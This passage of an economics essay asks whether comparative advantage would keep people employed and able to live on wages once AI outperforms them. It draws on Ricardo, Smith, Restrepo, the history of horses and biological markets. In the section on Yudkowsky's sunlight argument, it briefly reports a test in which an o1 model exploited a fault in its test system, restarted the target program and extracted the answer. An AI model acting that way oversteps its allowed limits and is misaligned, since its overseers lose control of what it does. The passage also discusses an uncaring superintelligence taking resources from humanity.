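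If the effects of different competitors add up, the competition equations show how several kinds of machine can together exclude people even when none could alone. Take a human population with a carrying capacity of 200, and one kind of machine with a population of 250 and a competition coefficient of 0.1. The machines take up the equivalent of 25 human places, so people can easily recover from low numbers. Eight such kinds, each in a different line of work, take up all 200 places, and people can no longer recover.

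Goldfeder and colleagues propose that the field aim for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which they define as intelligence that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans can do, and can also do useful things that humans can't. They don't claim that specialisation will leave humans with an advantage, and a collection of specialised AIs could meet their definition. If one did, the difference between one general AI and a thousand narrow ones would matter to engineers but wouldn't protect people's livelihoods.

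Specialisation could still protect people in tasks for which nobody has built a specialist AI system. Some tasks may be too rare or too local to justify the cost of training and running one. A shortage of chips might leave other tasks to people even where AI would do them better, which is the economists' argument from comparative advantage.

New kinds of work could give people a more temporary refuge. If people can learn an unfamiliar job in a week and a specialised AI needs a year of data and training, people could survive as the weaker plants do in the colonisation model, by moving to sites the stronger competitor has not reached. They would have to keep changing jobs, and there would have to be enough new work to live on.

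How long that refuge lasts depends on how fast AI can learn something new. Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to judge progress by this speed and to make adaptation as fast as possible. In the table above, raising the stronger species' colonisation rate fivefold, from 0.2 to 1, increased the rate the weaker species needed by a factor of 25.

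## How comparative advantage keeps a weaker producer employed

A worker can keep a job that a rival would do better if the rival has something more valuable to do. Economists have known this for two centuries and can prove it with four numbers. Whether it would protect people from AI depends largely on what stops AI's owners from adding more of it.

### Ricardo's two countries

In *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, Ricardo imagined England and Portugal each making cloth and wine. The first two columns of the table give the number of workers each country needs to make one unit in a year. The last two give the opportunity cost of that unit.

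| | Workers for cloth | Workers for wine | Cost of one cloth | Cost of one wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | 100 | 120 | 0.83 wine | 1.20 cloth |
| Portugal | 90 | 80 | 1.125 wine | 0.89 cloth |

Portugal needs fewer workers for both goods, so it has the absolute advantage in both. But to make one more unit of cloth, Portugal must move 90 workers out of its vineyards, where they would have made 90/80 = 1.125 units of wine. England gives up only 100/120 = 0.83 units of wine. England therefore has the comparative advantage in cloth, and Portugal has it in wine.

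Suppose England has 220 workers and Portugal 170, just enough for each country to make one unit of each good.

| | Total cloth | Total wine |
|---|---|---|
| Each country makes both | 2 | 2 |
| England makes only cloth, Portugal only wine | 2.2 | 2.125 |

The same 390 people now make more of both goods. England gains from trade if a unit of cloth buys more than 0.83 units of wine, and Portugal gains if it pays less than 1.125 units of wine for a unit of cloth. If they swap one unit for one, England ends up with 1.2 cloth and 1 wine, and Portugal with 1 cloth and 1.125 wine. The four labor figures don't determine where in that range the price will settle.

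Differences in productivity limit relative pay. Ricardo noted that when cloth trades for wine one for one, the product of 100 English workers exchanges for the product of 80 Portuguese workers. If workers receive everything they produce, an English worker then earns 80 percent of a Portuguese wage. At the two ends of the price range, the English worker would earn 67 or 90 percent, which match English productivity relative to Portuguese productivity in wine and in cloth. By the same reasoning, a person who is a thousandth as productive as an AI at one task and a hundredth as productive at another would earn between a thousandth and a hundredth of what the AI's time earns.

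### What the result assumes

England's cloth industry survives in Ricardo's example because workers and capital stay in their own countries instead of moving to the more productive one. He admitted that English capitalists, and consumers in both countries, would be better off if English capital and labour moved to Portugal and both goods were made there. If all 220 English workers moved and became as productive as the Portuguese, the 390 together could make about 2.29 units of each good, more than specialisation and trade would yield. Ricardo thought such moves were rare because owners feared for capital they could not watch over, and people disliked leaving home.

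Investors can decide whether land, steel and electricity support people or machines. In *Conversation with Noah Smith*, a 2024 email exchange, Newman asked why someone who cared only about output wouldn't put everything into more chip factories. Farmland could hold solar panels, and building materials could go into robots instead of houses. Smith answered that this would depend on the technology, and that a limit on the energy going to data centres would prevent it. The two agreed that people should have plenty of work if either nature or the law restricts how much AI anyone can build, though Newman doubted that nature would.

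Trade also requires that little be lost in the exchange. Suppose seawater ruins 14 percent of the cloth shipped to Portugal and 14 percent of the wine shipped back. England then gets at most 1.125 × 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.83 units of wine for each unit of cloth it ships, about as much wine as it could have made instead of the cloth. Trade stops even though neither country has become less productive.

Finally, each side needs secure property, so that it keeps what it makes and can refuse a bad offer. Otherwise the stronger side might take the weaker side's goods instead of trading for them.

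### Smith's doctor

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith applies the principle to a doctor. A unit of compute, meaning computing power, can produce $1,000 of value by handling a one-hour appointment, or $2,000 by working as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 of value in the same appointment. (These figures are the value of the work, not anybody's pay.)

If the AI sees the patient, it provides a $1,000 appointment but leaves $2,000 of engineering undone. If the human sees the patient, the AI can do the engineering, and together they produce $2,200. Having the AI see the patient would be better only if the human could produce more than $1,200 at something else, and Smith assumes that her other options are worth much less than that. In a market, the AI's owner won't rent out the compute for less than the $2,000 it can earn elsewhere. No patient will pay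 that for an appointment worth $1,000, so the patient sees the human doctor for a fee below $200.

Smith bases the argument on a producer-specific constraint because without one, the AI's owner wouldn't have to choose between uses for the AI. He gives the example of Marc, a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary but still employs him, because an hour spent typing would take an hour away from making deals. If Marc could make another Marc for less than the secretary's wage, he would have no reason to employ the secretary. Marc's constraint is time, and the corresponding constraint for AI is compute.

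In his 2026 preface, Smith says that good jobs depend on a constraint of this kind, though many readers took him to be promising them whatever happened. He gives two examples, a shortage of compute and restrictions on the land and energy that data centres may use. The restrictions would require a law, and comparative advantage explains why that law would protect jobs but is not a substitute for it.

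### If compute becomes abundant

One reader, Johannes Hoefler, asked whether the argument would still hold if AI became exponentially cheaper, as microchips and solar panels have. Smith replied that it would hold however abundant AI became, because more AI makes society richer, richer people want more from AI, and so the opportunity cost of using it for minor tasks keeps rising.

Compute can be cheap to produce and still expensive to divert. A chip that costs a dollar an hour to run and could earn $2,000 designing circuits is too valuable to use for a $1,000 appointment. But if there are enough chips for all the circuit design worth $2,000, the next chip will go to less valuable work. The price of compute depends on the least valuable job that still gets compute, and total wealth can rise while that price falls.

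Suppose people always spend the same share of their income on compute. The price is then

price = share × total income / amount of compute.

If income triples while compute grows tenfold, the price falls by 70 percent, for example from $2,000 to $600. The price would rise, as Smith expects, only if income grew faster than compute, which may happen but doesn't follow from abundance.

The fall in the price of compute matters to the doctor because, to compete, she has to offer patients at least as good a deal as renting the AI. A patient who rents the AI gains $1,000 minus the price of the compute, and one who sees the doctor gains $200 minus her fee.

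| Price of compute for the appointment | Patient's gain from the AI | Highest fee the human can charge |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | none | $200 |
| $950 | $50 | $150 |
| $850 | $150 | $50 |
| $800 | $200 | $0 |

If compute for an appointment cost less than $800, patients would choose the AI even if the human worked for free. Smith expects people in a very rich society to pay $2,000 for a doctor's appointment without hesitation, but they could spend that money on the AI, which is the better doctor. If both appointments became three times as valuable, the AI's would be worth $3,000 and the human's $600. With compute at $600, the patient would gain $2,400 from the AI, four times the gain from a free appointment with the human.

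This example is harsh because five mediocre diagnoses don't add up to one excellent one. In work where output does add up, such as picking apples, someone a fifth as fast as a machine can always compete by charging a fifth as much per hour, however cheap the machine becomes. The doctor may have to look for work of that kind, and her pay would then fall with the price of compute. Smith is therefore right that comparative advantage never disappears while compute is limited, but wrong to treat rising opportunity costs as guaranteed.

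It is unclear how cheap compute will get. Econlib cites a 280-fold fall between 2022 and 2024 in the cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. It argues that such falls can't continue for long, because shrinking today's chip features to the width of a carbon atom would increase density only about 140-fold. This underestimates the possible increase, because 140 is a ratio of lengths and density depends on area. Shrinking transistors that much in both directions would let about 20,000 times as many fit. Costs can also fall without smaller transistors, since better software can do the same work with fewer calculations. Econlib argues more persuasively that people find more uses for AI as it gets cheaper, which helps keep compute scarce.

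### The cost of hiring someone slower

Employers often train workers and inspect their work, and the expense can make a weaker worker unprofitable to hire at any wage. The Portuguese merchants in Ricardo's example don't have to do either for English weavers.

Suppose Marc can type a letter in ten minutes. Telling his secretary what to write takes Marc two minutes, and checking the result takes two more. One in ten of the secretary's letters contains a mistake that takes Marc twenty minutes to fix, which averages two minutes a letter. Delegating a letter therefore takes six minutes of Marc's time and saves him four. If Marc learns to type a letter in five minutes and nothing else changes, he loses a minute on every letter he delegates, so he would turn the secretary down even if the secretary offered to work for free.

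An AI that became faster at typing would probably become faster at explaining and checking too, so the balance might not shift so sharply. But a faster AI wouldn't reduce the damage from a human mistake or the time spent waiting for a person. Suppose a factory that makes $10,000 worth of goods an hour has to stop while someone inspects a fault. If an AI needs one minute and a person needs an hour, waiting for the person costs about $9,800 more in lost output. The factory would therefore pay up to about $9,800 more for the AI's minute than for the person's hour.

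People would be more likely to keep work that no other task has to wait for and that an AI can easily check. Parcel delivery might qualify, because a photograph can show that the parcel arrived. At present, the difficulty of delegating and checking work often protects people instead, because firms need someone to instruct an AI and catch its mistakes.

Retraining adds another delay. Smith worries that medicine could pass from people to AI and then return to people ten years later, once compute had become too valuable to use for appointments. By then, medical schools might have declined, so there could be hardly any human doctors to hire even if they had the comparative advantage.

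### Employment in 2025 and 2026

So far, the American evidence shows no general loss of jobs but some signs of trouble for young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment grew by about 6 percent in the whole sample and by about 4 percent in the fifth of occupations where language models could take over the most tasks.

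Workers aged 22 to 25 did worse. Their employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed group was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other occupations (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). This gap had been 15 percent in July 2025. It came mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them.

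Experienced workers in exposed occupations showed no comparable gap. This is evidence against explanations such as falling demand for software, which should affect everyone in an occupation. But the gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for education, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Exposed and less exposed occupations had also begun to diverge in some ways before ChatGPT's release. The researchers present their findings as descriptive and don't claim to have measured AI's causal effect.

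Government records show something similar. *You’re (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper, found that employment of workers aged 22 to 24 in the most exposed combinations of industry and state fell by 12 percent over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. But hiring dropped immediately, before many firms could have been relying on the new tool, so something else probably contributed.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no unusual rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the US government's monthly household survey for June, July and August 2026. According to Infobae's *El desempleo de los graduados universitarios en EE. UU. no empeora* (2026), the unemployment rate was 7.3 percent among graduates aged 22 to 25 who had not gone on to further study. Summer rates since 2022 had ranged from 6.3 to 7.8 percent. Recent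 graduates' unemployment had not risen significantly compared with that of older graduates or of young people without degrees. Including those who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either.

Fairlie and Wu did find some link between unemployment and occupations that people can do remotely. One possible explanation, which Infobae attributes to the Harvard economist David Deming, is that firms see less value in hiring beginners who will work from home. Deming says junior hiring began to fall six months before ChatGPT's release.

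The two main studies can both be right. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop lowers employment in exposed occupations without raising unemployment. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites a New York Fed estimate that 42 percent of recent graduates were underemployed in the second quarter of 2026, meaning they had jobs that don't usually require a degree. Comparative advantage predicts such moves, because it implies that displaced workers will find other work, though not necessarily work they like as much.

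Other studies are just as mixed. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* found that unemployment had risen over three years for young people both with and without degrees. Those without degrees are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI, so AI is unlikely to be the main cause. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) found that unemployment among graduates from more exposed occupations had risen by 0.55 percentage points, even though the number of graduates working in those occupations had grown and graduates' hourly pay had risen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes research finding that demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply after ChatGPT's release, while demand for machine learning programming rose by 24 percent.

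None of these studies can test Smith's claim, because it concerns a time when AI does everything better than people. Many people now have jobs because AI can't do all of their work. Econlib gives the example of radiologists, who keep their jobs although algorithms can read chest X-rays better than they can. Radiologists also talk to patients and decide on treatment. If they still do these things better than AI, they have an absolute advantage in them, and their employment is little evidence of what would happen once they lost it. Job losses wouldn't refute Smith either, since he expects people to change jobs as their comparative advantage changes.

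Researchers could get closer to testing Smith's argument by studying tasks that AI already does better than people. If employers still paid people for those tasks because compute was too valuable elsewhere, that would support the argument, but not if they did so only because of regulation, habit or distrust of machines.

Even decades of rising wages might not show that wages will stay high. Smith summarises a model by the economists Korinek and Suh in which machines take over one task after another. While a few tasks remain that only people can do, wages can keep rising, because everything the machines produce makes those tasks more valuable. When machines take over the last one, people become poor substitutes for them, and wages suddenly drop a long way, though not to zero. The drop would be hard to predict from the previous year's wage data.

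## When market wages fall below the cost of living

Even if comparative advantage keeps people in work, their wages could be too low to live on. Horses are the usual example of workers who kept a comparative advantage even after their upkeep cost more than they earned.

### Horses before and after the tractor

For most of the nineteenth century, new machines created more work for horses than they took away. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* reports that daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester fell from twenty-nine in early 1830 to one in 1833, because passengers switched to the railway. But people and goods still had to get to the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. In the United States, the horse population grew from 4.3 million in 1840 to 27.3 million in 1920, according to Economic Forces' *You are not a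 horse* (2026).

Tractors, cars and lorries replaced horses in nearly every job. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) reported almost 26 million horses and mules on American farms in 1920 and fewer than 3.4 million in 1958.

Horses lived on land that had other uses. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, estimate that a mature farm horse needed about three acres of cropland a year for feed. Between 1880 and 1920, farm horses and mules ate the produce of roughly 22 percent of harvested American cropland. As tractors replaced these animals, farmers switched from growing feed for them to growing food and fibre for people. The cropland used to feed horses and mules, including those in cities and mines, fell from 93 million acres in 1915 to 5 million in 1960. Cattle took over most of the horses' pasture.

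*Learning (more) from horse employment history* uses an example to explain why comparative advantage didn't save the horse. A horse can plough 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile). A tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The horse gives up 5 ton-miles for each acre it ploughs and the tractor gives up 10, so the horse has the comparative advantage in ploughing. By ploughing an acre, it frees the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles. If haulage earns 10 cents per ton-mile, the horse is worth $1 a day. The farmer will keep the horse if its upkeep is 80 cents a day but not if it is $1.20, although its comparative advantage is the same in both cases.

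The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, but this didn't solve the problem because horses also needed stables, vets and the farmer's time. Olmstead and Rhode cite a government estimate that by 1944 tractors were saving American farmers 940 million hours of field work a year and another 760 million hours of caring for animals. AI could likewise make food cheaper while people still couldn't afford rent or medical care.

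Some horses kept working where a tractor cost too much for the job, as it did on many small cotton and tobacco farms. According to Csorba, about a third of American farms used a horse or mule for at least one day in 1956, though most of those used their animals for fewer than ten days.

The horse and mule population could collapse without mass slaughter. In 1940, the number killed in inspected slaughterhouses was only 6 percent of the number that disappeared from farms, although this had risen to 49 percent by 1956. Presumably many of the others died of old age and their owners didn't replace them. Unlike horses and mules, people decide for themselves whether to have children, so the human population needn't follow employers' demand as closely.

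### Tabarrok's reasons for expecting better

In *What about the horses?*, Tabarrok argues that engines were nearly perfect substitutes for horses, but that AI won't be one for people. A perfect substitute, in his sense, replaces workers at the same rate in every task. To be one, an AI that does the work of ten programmers would also have to do the work of ten mechanics or ten piano teachers. If AI's advantage varies between tasks, adding more AI lets people specialise and produce more. Tabarrok admits that people's pay could still fall, because AI might make the goods they specialise in so abundant that prices drop faster than people's output rises.

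But horses and engines weren't perfect substitutes either. In the ploughing example, the tractor is five times as good as the horse at one job and ten times as good at the other. Commenters under Tabarrok's essay add that horses could reproduce, find their own food and learn new skills. These advantages didn't save most horses, partly because factories could build engines faster than people could breed horses.

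Tabarrok also argues that people, unlike horses, can use new technology and equipment. Food has become cheap, but farmers still earn a living because a farmer with a tractor grows so much of it. A horse can't drive a tractor, but horses did benefit from some inventions. A horse could tow about fifty times as much cargo along a canal as it could pull in a cart. Investors stopped equipping horses when it became more profitable to build machines that didn't need them.

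An author comment on *Learning (more) from horse employment history* describes a small model in which investors choose between buying robots that work alone and buying equipment for human workers. Under the usual assumption that equipment earns a third of the income from human work, wages fall unless technology for human workers improves at least a third as fast as robots do. If robots improve by 10 percent a year and technology for human workers by 2 percent, wages fall by about 2 percent a year.

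Tabarrok's remaining reason is that people own AI and will spend some of the profits on things other people make. Horses owned nothing and had no say in what their owners bought. This is the clearest difference between people and horses, but it protects people as owners and customers more than as workers.

He thinks the worst case would be fairly expensive robots with roughly human intelligence, which could replace many workers without making society much richer. Cheap robots might push wages even lower, but it would then be easier to support people who couldn't earn enough.

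### When a person can live on wages

We can compare a person's earnings with the cost of living in the same way. We made up the simplified condition below for this comparison, and it does not come from any economist's model.

Suppose an AI can replace a day of human work by using k units of energy at price p, plus chips that cost f. No employer will pay a person more than the AI would cost, so

wage ≤ kp + f.

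Suppose also that a person needs s units of energy a day, including the energy used to produce their food, heating and other goods. Their cost of living is sp, so they can live on wages only if

**kp + f ≥ sp.**

Let k be 20, s be 100 and f be $150.

| Price of a unit of energy | Highest possible daily wage | Daily cost of living |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $160 | $50 |
| $1.00 | $170 | $100 |
| $1.875 | $187.50 | $187.50 |
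| $3.00 | $210 | $300 |

Once energy costs more than $1.875, no employer will pay enough to live on. The highest possible wage keeps rising in dollars, but the cost of living rises five times as fast.

Cheaper chips can also push wages below the cost of living, even if energy prices don't change. The critical energy price, above which people can no longer live on wages, is f / (s − k). If the chip cost falls from $150 to $40, this critical price falls to $0.50.

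If chips cost nothing, the price of energy cancels out, and the person can live on wages only if k is at least s. The side that needs less energy then outcompetes the other at any energy price, as under the R* rule. The chip cost, f, comes from Smith's compute constraint, and in the example it keeps people employable even though they use five times as much energy as the AI.

Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee a living wage, because competition between workers could push pay below the maximum. Comparative advantage still matters because k and f differ between jobs, so a person can look for work where the AI's costs are highest. But even the best available job may pay too little to live on. A commenter under Tabarrok's essay describes the body's energy needs as a "biologically-imposed minimum wage" of about 100 watts, an idea another commenter credits to Grant Slatton. Nobody whose pay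 can't cover those needs can live for long without another source of income.

### Many more workers

Matthew Barnett reaches a similar conclusion by treating AI as additional labour. Tabarrok describes Barnett's 2025 argument as using a Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard formula for how labour and capital (such as machines and buildings) combine to produce output. In a common version of that formula,

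wage is proportional to technology × (capital / labour)^(1/3).

If AI increases the labour supply tenfold while capital and technology stay the same, wages fall by 54 percent. They recover if investors also increase capital tenfold, but that could take a long time, and the recovery might never be complete if the best factory sites run out. But Barnett thinks AI could also speed up innovation enough to outweigh the harm to wages. Technology would have to become a little over twice as productive to offset the tenfold rise in labour.

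Tabarrok replies that the human labour force has grown enormously and wages have still risen, because capital and technology grew faster. That record is encouraging, but an AI workforce could expand much faster than the human one did.

Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that a human population tends to grow until most people can barely support themselves. The number of AI workers could grow in a similar way. If investors keep adding AI workers as long as each new one earns more than it costs, the price of their labour will fall towards the cost of running them, which could be much less than it costs to keep a person alive. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz warned of a possible "Malthusian destiny" for humanity in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017).

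### The price of sunlight

Yudkowsky (2024) considers an extreme case of competition for a shared input in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He responds to the claim that superintelligences, AI systems far more capable than any human, would leave Earth alone because the solar system has so many other resources.

Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. If an AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for Earth would reduce its energy supply by that fraction. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Arnault's wealth doesn't mean he will give $77 to anyone who asks. Similarly, a superintelligence wouldn't necessarily spare Earth's sunlight just because it would lose so little energy by doing so.

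People might not be able to buy the sunlight either. You could sell Arnault a biscuit for $77 only if he valued it that highly and couldn't get one for less elsewhere. Similarly, people could pay for Earth's sunlight only if they used it to make something the AI valued more than whatever it could make with the same light, and comparative advantage doesn't imply that they would be able to.

The AI may be short of solar collectors, not sunlight. Until it has used all the light that is easier to reach, it loses nothing by leaving Earth's share alone. This is a good reason to expect some delay, but the argument fails if the AI can keep building collectors until sunlight becomes scarce.

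Another reply is that sparing Earth would take so few resources that even a faint concern for people would be enough. Yudkowsky largely accepts this. He calculates that 800 gigawatts, or 100 watts for each of eight billion people, could keep everyone alive, which is a tiny part of the sunlight that reaches Earth. He therefore thinks the outcome depends on whether the AI cares about people, and hardly at all on the size of the solar system. Random generosity wouldn't be enough, because Arnault could give away $77 only about two billion times before he ran out of money, and there are far more than two billion things he could spend it on.

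Some AI systems might also seek only a little energy. Yudkowsky answers that if an AI settled in the woods with one solar panel, its developer would consider it a failure and build a more ambitious one. He cites a security test of OpenAI's o1 model in which the program that the model was supposed to break into failed to start. The model found a fault in the test system, started a new copy of the program and made it output the answer. This example shows persistence at an assigned task, but it is weaker evidence that an AI would seek all the Sun's energy.

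Yudkowsky's argument is about an AI that controls the sunlight and doesn't care about people, so it doesn't predict wages in an economy where people own the land, the power stations and the AI.

### Restrepo's limit on wages

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, starts from nearly the opposite assumption, that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. In his model, AI can do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of computing, and the total supply of computing keeps growing. He divides work into two types. Bottleneck work, which in his examples includes producing energy and feeding people, has to expand for the economy to keep growing, or else its value rises without limit. Supplementary work, which his slides call accessory work, can stay at the same level without holding back growth. This might include hospitality and crafts.

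AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. This is consistent with Ricardo's theory, which doesn't require the larger producer to specialise completely. Suppose AI has the comparative advantage in bread and people have it in wine. If each specialised, bread output would grow with computing power while wine output stayed the same. Eventually another bottle would be worth so much more than another loaf that AI's owners would start making wine as well.

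Once AI does a job, a person doing the same job can earn only the value of the computing they save. If replacing an accountant for a year takes 50 units of computing, and each unit earns $1,000 elsewhere, the accountant earns $50,000. People whose supplementary work remains unautomated earn less than it would cost to replace them, because employers would automate their jobs if they earned more. Waiters, for example, might keep their jobs permanently, but only because they cost less than the computing needed to replace them.

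Let H be the computing needed to replace all human work and Q the computing the economy has. Labour's share of total income can't exceed

H / (Q + H).

If H and Q are both 100, labour can receive at most half of all income. The limit falls to 10 percent when Q reaches 900, and to 1 percent when Q reaches 9,900. Total wages needn't fall, because the economy is by then fifty times as large, but nearly all the additional income goes to the owners of computing.

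Restrepo's figures suggest this limit is still far off. He cites estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain at least 10¹⁶. Eight billion brains would then have about 80,000 times the computers' capacity. This comparison is very rough, partly because the estimate for computers dates from 2023 and replacing a worker may take much more or much less computing than their brain uses.

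Restrepo also concludes that average wages would be at least as high as before AI. If they weren't, a representative group of workers could set up an economy without AI and produce what they used to. But he accepts that this argument fails if the group needs other scarce resources, because it would have to compete with the AI economy for them. He expects the harm to be limited, since AI would help increase the supply of land and energy. Even if it didn't, he argues, total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise. That total could rise while wages fell, which would leave people who own no land worse off.

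Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, doubt that workers would benefit so reliably. They point out that Restrepo's results hold only if AI replaces materials, space and energy as well as labour. They also note that the economy is already partly automated, so workers could do better under full automation than with no automation and still do worse than today.

### Whether computing stays scarce

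In Restrepo's model, more computing is always useful. Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs considered what would happen if AI ran out of problems worth solving. Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, summarises and extends their analysis.

If there are more problems than the available AI can handle, computing has a positive price and everyone has work. People who know less than the AI work with its help, and people who know more solve the problems it can't. If there is more computing than AI can use and AI can work alone, some chips go unused and the price of computing falls to zero. Everyone who knows less than the AI loses their job, and most of the income goes to whoever controls the problems.

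The result changes if AI is just as abundant but solving each problem still requires a person at some stage, perhaps to take legal responsibility. Human time is then the scarce resource, so all the income goes to workers.

Garicano adds that businesses can create new problems for AI to solve, but they have to pay to specify the task, supply the data and check the result. Suppose an AI solves 80 percent of a certain kind of problem, and each solution is worth $100. If preparing each problem costs $30, businesses will keep preparing them until computing is scarce again, and computing will earn $50 per problem. If preparation costs $90, businesses won't prepare any, and the price of computing will stay at zero.

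This helps explain what would determine f in the survival condition. A shortage of profitable tasks could reduce the chip cost to zero, leaving people to compete with AI only on energy use. Garicano says that new problems can prevent a collapse, but he means that wages stay above zero. A low price for computing would keep wages above zero without giving people enough to live on.

### Income from property, taxes and human services

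People can survive on low wages if they also own something valuable. In the earlier example, energy at $3 a unit left even the best-paid worker $90 a day short. Someone who owned a source of 30 units a day could cover that gap by selling them. Someone who owned 80 units a day could live at any energy price, because their income from energy and wages would rise by as much as their living costs. Land or shares in AI companies could provide similar protection, but many people own little besides their ability to work. Property also depends on politics, because owners need courts and police to enforce their claims.

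Governments could tax AI's owners and give everyone an income, or treat computing as a public resource and share the proceeds. Restrepo mentions both possibilities. If 99 percent of all income comes from computing, a 1 percent tax on that income, paid out to everyone else, would almost double what they receive. Korinek and Stiglitz found that, under plausible conditions, taxes could compensate those who lose out.

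Such a tax would be hard to pass and to keep. Thompson and colleagues warn that shareholders in AI companies, who would pay the tax, could gain overwhelming political power. Smith expects most governments to limit AI's energy use or tax its owners before letting people starve. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI* objects that this is a political prediction, whereas Smith had set out to make an economic argument.

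People might also keep paying for some work because a human does it. Economic Forces describes experiments in which people valued an artwork more when others couldn't buy the same one, by 44 percent for human-made art and 21 percent for AI-generated art. As people have become richer, they have spent a larger share of their income on services such as healthcare and restaurants, which employ many people.

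Suppose AI takes over activities that make up 85 percent of spending, and human labour receives 30 percent of the rest. Labour's share of income would then be 4.5 percent. If that share is about 60 percent now, the economy would have to grow more than thirteenfold for total wages to stay the same.

The economist Philip Trammell, whose argument Economic Forces summarises, doubts that human services will keep their share of demand as AI invents more alternatives. Original Coca-Cola once had half the American soft drink market, but its share fell below 20 percent as new drinks appeared. An evening at a concert also takes up time that someone could spend on AI entertainment. Restrepo thinks even a form of art everyone considered priceless would bring rising wages to only a few people.

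Horses have found work of this kind too. Olmstead and Rhode cite a survey that counted 5.3 million horses in the United States in 1999, about a fifth of the peak. Few farms needed them by then, but people kept many for riding and racing, which require a horse.

People can prefer human musicians without any law requiring it, so demand for them depends less directly on politics. But if most people can't live on wages, they will need income from property or transfers before they can pay one another to perform.

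## When a stronger party trades, ignores or takes

Income from property can support people who earn too little, but only if they keep the property. Ricardo's example assumes that ownership is secure, because Portugal either trades with England or leaves it alone. A much stronger party may also be able to take what the weaker one owns.

### Three options and their payoffs

A hypothetical farming company buys baskets from a neighboring village instead of making them. This saves it $50,000 a year, but it spends $10,000 a year on negotiating, transport and checking the goods. If it drove the villagers out, it could earn $90,000 a year by growing wheat on their land, though the seizure would cost $400,000. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a permanent income is worth twenty times its yearly amount.

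| Option | Calculation | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Trade | ($50,000 − $10,000) × 20 | $800,000 |
| Ignore | nothing gained, nothing spent | $0 |
| Take | $90,000 × 20 − $400,000 | $1,400,000 |

The villagers have a comparative advantage in baskets, and trade with them is profitable, but the company gains more by taking their land. Trade would be more profitable than seizure only if seizing the land cost more than $1 million.

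The company could also buy the land. If the villagers would accept $600,000, buying would be worth $1.2 million to the company, more than the basket trade but less than seizure. If seizure cost $700,000, buying would be the best option, and the villagers would be paid because seizing their land cost more than buying it.

A stronger party can hurt a weaker one as much by ignoring it as by robbing it. Planters cleared Borneo's forests as if the land were empty, not out of hostility toward the orangutans that lived there.

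### Trade without law

Animals and plants trade without courts or police. Cleaner fish swim into the mouths of much larger predators and eat the debris on their teeth. A predator could swallow the cleaner, but that would give it one small meal instead of many cleanings.

Ronald Noë and Peter Hammerstein (1994) called such exchanges biological markets. In their theory, each side can choose between partners, so supply and demand affect how much each side gives. Some caterpillars, for example, feed nectar to ants that guard them. When these ants are scarce, a caterpillar should have to offer more nectar.

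The ecologists Mark Schwartz and Jason Hoeksema applied comparative advantage to plants and the fungi that live on their roots. According to Science News (1998), they proposed that a species will often do better if it specialises in the resource it is relatively good at acquiring and trades for the other.

Suppose a plant can use the same effort to get twelve units of carbon or six of phosphorus, and a fungus can get one of carbon or four of phosphorus. The plant is better at both. But the plant gives up two units of carbon for each unit of phosphorus it gets, while the fungus gives up only a quarter of a unit, so both gain if they exchange one for one. Neither has to understand the exchange, because natural selection can favour individuals that trade.

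Partners can still cheat by taking without giving. The main protection is that the other side can trade with someone else. Some plants send more sugar to the roots where fungi supply more phosphorus. When ants tend two kinds of aphid, they give more protection to the kind they prefer, and predators then eat more of the other kind.

These protections last only while each side needs something from the other. *Expanding comparative-advantage biological market models* shows that the benefit of exchange depends on what each partner requires and what it can acquire. In well-fertilised soil, where roots can get enough phosphorus by themselves, a fungus may take more from a plant than it gives. Ants eat some of the aphids they tend, and apparently eat more when they have another source of sugar.

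So trade doesn't require law, but the natural examples aren't very reassuring for a partner that has become unnecessary.

### Why people don't trade with ants

People who doubt that advanced AI would trade with humans often say that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), a researcher at AI Impacts, replied that ants could offer humans many useful services, such as cleaning pipes, carrying glue into cracks, chasing away other insects or checking foundations for rot.

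She estimated what this work might cost. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day. That much sugar would cost around $3, so she guessed $5 would be enough to attract them. A colony of meat ants can strip a small carcass at about 70 grams a day. The crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria might weigh 50 grams, so the colony could clean the floor for $5 a day. Human cleaners in the United States charge about $35 an hour.

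Grace thinks people don't trade with ants because they can't tell the ants what they want or would give in return. Ants may also lack the memory to keep a promise made five minutes earlier. Even a very simple message would help, such as an offer of honey in the garden if the ants left the house.

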